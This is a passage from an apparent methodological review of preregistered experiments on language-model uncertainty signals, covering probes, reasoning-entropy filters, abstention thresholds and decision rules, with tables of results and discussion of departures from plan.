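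Tran trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user had challenged the answer and suggested a plausible wrong one. Tran's first registered hypothesis was that the probe would be better than stated confidence at predicting whether the second answer was right. The second was that persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the probe's estimate.

Stated confidence fell by 0.17, so the second hypothesis failed. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and met neither registered threshold. Tran's entry for the plan lists this result as "inconclusive", which is more accurate than "failure". The plan also specified that the project would then continue with no surviving hypothesis. Tran reported both results and labelled nearly everything that followed as exploratory.

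One exploratory comparison used 195 TriviaQA questions and Qwen2.5 (7B). The table shows AUROCs, with the probe scored on questions it hadn't been trained on.

| Signal | Before persuasion | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

After persuasion, the probe did worse than stated confidence, the opposite of what Tran had predicted, while P(True) continued to perform well. The P(True) result is the most interesting in the table, but it needs its own registered test because neither registered hypothesis covered it and it comes from one model and one kind of message.

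Another finding shows why exploratory results should be labeled as such. The probe's score rose on answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again or agreed, in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. But Tran had scored the probe on the same questions used to train it. On held-out questions, the finding held for Qwen2.5 (7B), had some support from Llama 3 (8B), and did not hold for the other four models tested.

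### Five hypotheses about reasoning entropy

The signal that Cochran tested comes from an earlier 2026 study by Zhao. It follows a model's uncertainty through a single chain of reasoning:

1. Stop after each reasoning step and have the model finish the problem five times.
2. Compute the entropy of the five final answers.
3. Trust the chain if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

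If the five answers split 3–2, then 4–1, and finally all agree, the entropies are 0.67, 0.50 and 0 (using natural logarithms), and the chain passes because entropy falls at every step. If the first two splits are swapped, it fails. Zhao reported that a fall at every step predicted correctness but the total drop in entropy did not.

Cochran ran four open models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and the 500 harder problems of MATH-500. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 (7B), the main model, except in the fourth row, which compares a reasoning model with the average of the other three.

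| Registered hypothesis | Criterion | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass are right more often | Interval above zero on both | +9.6 points | +27.5 points | Supported |
| The total drop hardly predicts correctness | Rank correlation within ±0.10 | −0.018 | +0.414 | Met on GSM8K only |
| More rises in entropy mean fewer right answers | Correlation interval below zero | −0.169 | −0.338 | Supported |
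| The gap may differ in a reasoning model | Estimate only | +31.6 points | −9.0 points | Too few cases |
| A trained filter accepts fewer wrong answers than the pass/fail test | Interval above zero at equal coverage | +1.4 points | +15.5 points | Supported after a correction |

For the last verdict, the plan called for the filter and the pass/fail test to accept the same number of answers. But many of the filter's scores were tied, and the original code accepted whole groups of tied answers at once. On GSM8K the filter accepted 87% of answers, against 59% for the pass/fail test, and its improvement wasn't significant on either dataset. Cochran then broke the ties at random, without using the correctness labels, and averaged over 100 draws. At equal coverage, the intervals for the improvement excluded zero. The correction follows the plan more closely, but this success is less secure than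 the first and third because Cochran chose the tie-breaking rule after seeing the original result.

The original code also left out the registered Holm correction. Cochran disclosed the omission and applied the correction afterwards, which changed no verdicts because the largest of the four p-values was about 0.000009. Other departures from the plan could matter more. Cochran did not run six planned analyses, including a repeat with three random seeds. The prompt specified one step per line, but the program relied on blank lines to separate steps. This mismatch excluded 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems.

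The first hypothesis was well supported, but its rule didn't require the signal to beat a baseline that needs less compute. In an exploratory comparison, entropy at the last step alone had a higher AUROC than the pass/fail test in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For the main model on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.771 for last-step entropy and 0.569 for the pass/fail test. Last-step entropy needs five samples in total, instead of five at every step.

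This comparison is somewhat unfair to the pass/fail test in two ways. First, a pass/fail score has only two values, which limits its AUROC, although last-step entropy also beat the number of rises in seven of the eight combinations. Second, Cochran marked correctness by the majority of the same five last-step answers that determine the entropy. When Cochran marked 100 problems by the chain's own answer instead, the AUROC of last-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, still well above the pass/fail test's 0.541. The new signal would probably have failed if the rule had named last-step entropy as a baseline.

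### Detected, but too small to matter

Moon's prompts told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold, such as 0.75. At that threshold, an abstention earned 0.75 points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. The main test gave 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA to 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

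| Registered hypothesis | Estimate | Detected? | Preset size band |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 checkpoints score below a policy of always abstaining | 12 of 12 | Yes | – |
| Decisions follow the threshold when the prompt supplies the chance of being right | 0.037, where 1 is full compliance | Yes | Clear no |
| Models answer more often when their stated confidence exceeds the threshold | 0.062 | Yes | Clear no |
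| Models withhold more right answers than P(True) would | 0.068 | Yes | Clear yes or in between |
| Models withhold more right answers than P(IK) would | −0.059 | No | Clear no |
| Preference training raises overconfidence on multiple-choice questions | 0.093 | Yes | – |
| A higher threshold raises abstention when the prompt offers "I abstain" as a reply | −0.8 points | No | Clear no |

Holm's correction covered the first six rows. Moon added the last hypothesis later, before any data for it existed, and tested it separately. For the second row, an estimate of at least 0.30 would have counted as a clear yes, and a 95% interval ending below 0.10 as a clear no. The interval ended at 0.039, so the result was a clear no. Without these cutoffs, Moon could have cited the p-value, which was below 0.001, and reported that models respond to the threshold, even though the response was close to zero.

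The comparison with P(True) matters most for choosing a signal. Moon counted the right answers each model withheld by abstaining and compared that with the number P(True) would have withheld by rejecting the same number of answers, those it scored lowest. The models withheld about seven more right answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have. This was a clear yes under the original rule because the estimate exceeded 0.05. Under a stricter rule that Moon added before grading, the result was intermediate because the lower end of the interval was 0.012.

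The advantage also depended on details of the analysis. A model's answer can change when the prompt states a threshold, and two planned ways of allowing for this gave 0.013 and 0.148. When Moon replaced the language-model grader with fixed text-matching rules, the conclusions about stated confidence and P(IK) changed. The original grader deserves more trust, since it agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample, while the text rules agreed on 84%. P(True) may well choose better than the models do, but these results don't establish that it does.

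### When the test couldn't have found the signal

A negative result can mean that a signal is useless or that the test couldn't have detected a useful one. *Before the Choice* shows how easily a strict rule can fail to distinguish the two. Gemma 4 (31B) chose between two paths through a small graph, and the researcher used a probe to try to identify a state on the path not taken. The researcher paired slightly different versions of each graph and counted a success only if the probe was right on both, which happens about 2.8% of the time by chance.

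The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs that the researcher had sealed until the final test. A baseline using a few features of the prompt and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. The probe beat only one of its four registered baselines, so the verdict was "not met". The researcher kept to the rule even though the probe had already done badly on the development data. Without a fixed plan, a researcher might have kept changing the layer or the scoring at that point.

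The rule also required at least 180 pairs from 100 families of graphs, and the test had enough of both. But in later exploratory work, this type of probe couldn't reliably identify even state names printed in the prompt. The probe wasn't sensitive enough, so its failure is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

The follow-up therefore included a positive control, a test on something the probe should be able to find. The probe had to identify a state on the chosen path with at least 80% accuracy before a negative result on the unchosen path would count. It reached only 40% at first, and the researcher called the main result inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, it reached 89% on the chosen path and 52% on the unchosen path, where chance was 50%. The researcher then dropped a planned final test because, with 600 families, it would have had only about a 35% chance of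 detecting so small an effect.

The uncertainty studies had similar problems. Cochran's reasoning model produced only 17 passing chains on GSM8K and three on MATH-500, so the estimates of +31.6 and −9.0 points are almost meaningless. The plan committed Cochran to reporting the estimates whichever direction they went, which discouraged presenting one of them as a discovery. If the plan had also required a minimum number of passing chains, the result would automatically have been "no verdict". The number of rises still predicted correctness in that model, so the problem was with the pass/fail cut-off rather than the underlying signal.

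In a second set of registered tests, Moon trained a model to state better-calibrated confidence, but the results did not support the hypothesis that this would work. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% confidence in about 99% of their answers. Because they had learned little more than to repeat one number, the result is evidence against that training run, not against stated confidence in general. The same training produced varied confidences in a Qwen model.

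By contrast, the near-zero response to stated thresholds is good evidence of a real failure, because the same test can detect a response when there is one. It gave 0.46 for the larger Qwen3 (14B), though on only 20 questions.

### Thresholds that were badly chosen

Tran later registered two more studies of whether models correct persistent errors, though neither tests an uncertainty signal. Both examined the claim that a follow-up message containing no answer doesn't help. The claim would fail for a model if such a message repaired at least 15% of its errors. Every observed rate was below 15%, but the rule shows how a threshold can be set so high that results stay below it too easily.

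The rule did not account for uncertainty in the observed repair rate. One model had 61 errors, so ten repairs would have exceeded the 15% threshold. A message with a true repair rate of 20% would still have produced nine or fewer repairs about one time in five. Tran acknowledges that observing a rate below 15% is weaker evidence than ruling out a true rate that high. A later run with nearly 300 new errors for each of two models ruled it out for repeated questions, fresh chats and an option to abstain, but not for a message that invited an answer without supplying one. For that message, marking the earlier answers differently also put one model at exactly 15%, which was enough to reverse the registered verdict.

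Moon's bands had a different kind of gap. Three predictions about the training experiments applied only if the main results fell into certain bands. One was for a model that clearly followed thresholds and another for a model that clearly didn't, but the model tested scored in between. The third required a larger advantage for P(IK) than Moon found. None of the predictions applied, so the experiments couldn't test them.

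Merin set a threshold of 0.15 for one result, which fell short at 0.118. It then set a threshold of 0.025 for the next study, whose result of 0.052 passed but would have failed the earlier threshold. Merin discloses this, and readers can treat the second result as exploratory.

Merin's best use of a preset "unclear" verdict was in a test of whether a model carries a partial result forward to its answer. Merin replaced the activations between the partial result and the answer with those from another problem. The verdict would be "yes" if the answer changed to the other problem's in at least 10% of pairs, and "no" if the interval ended below 2%. The answer changed in about 8% of pairs, with intervals from roughly 6% to 11%, so the verdict was "unclear". The sample was reasonably large, with 1,000 pairs of each type, and the true rate probably lies between the two thresholds or close to the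 upper one. More data might never produce a "yes" or a "no". A decision rule for uncertainty signals should therefore require the interval to be reported with every "unclear" verdict, so that readers can tell whether the test was too small or the effect fell between the thresholds.
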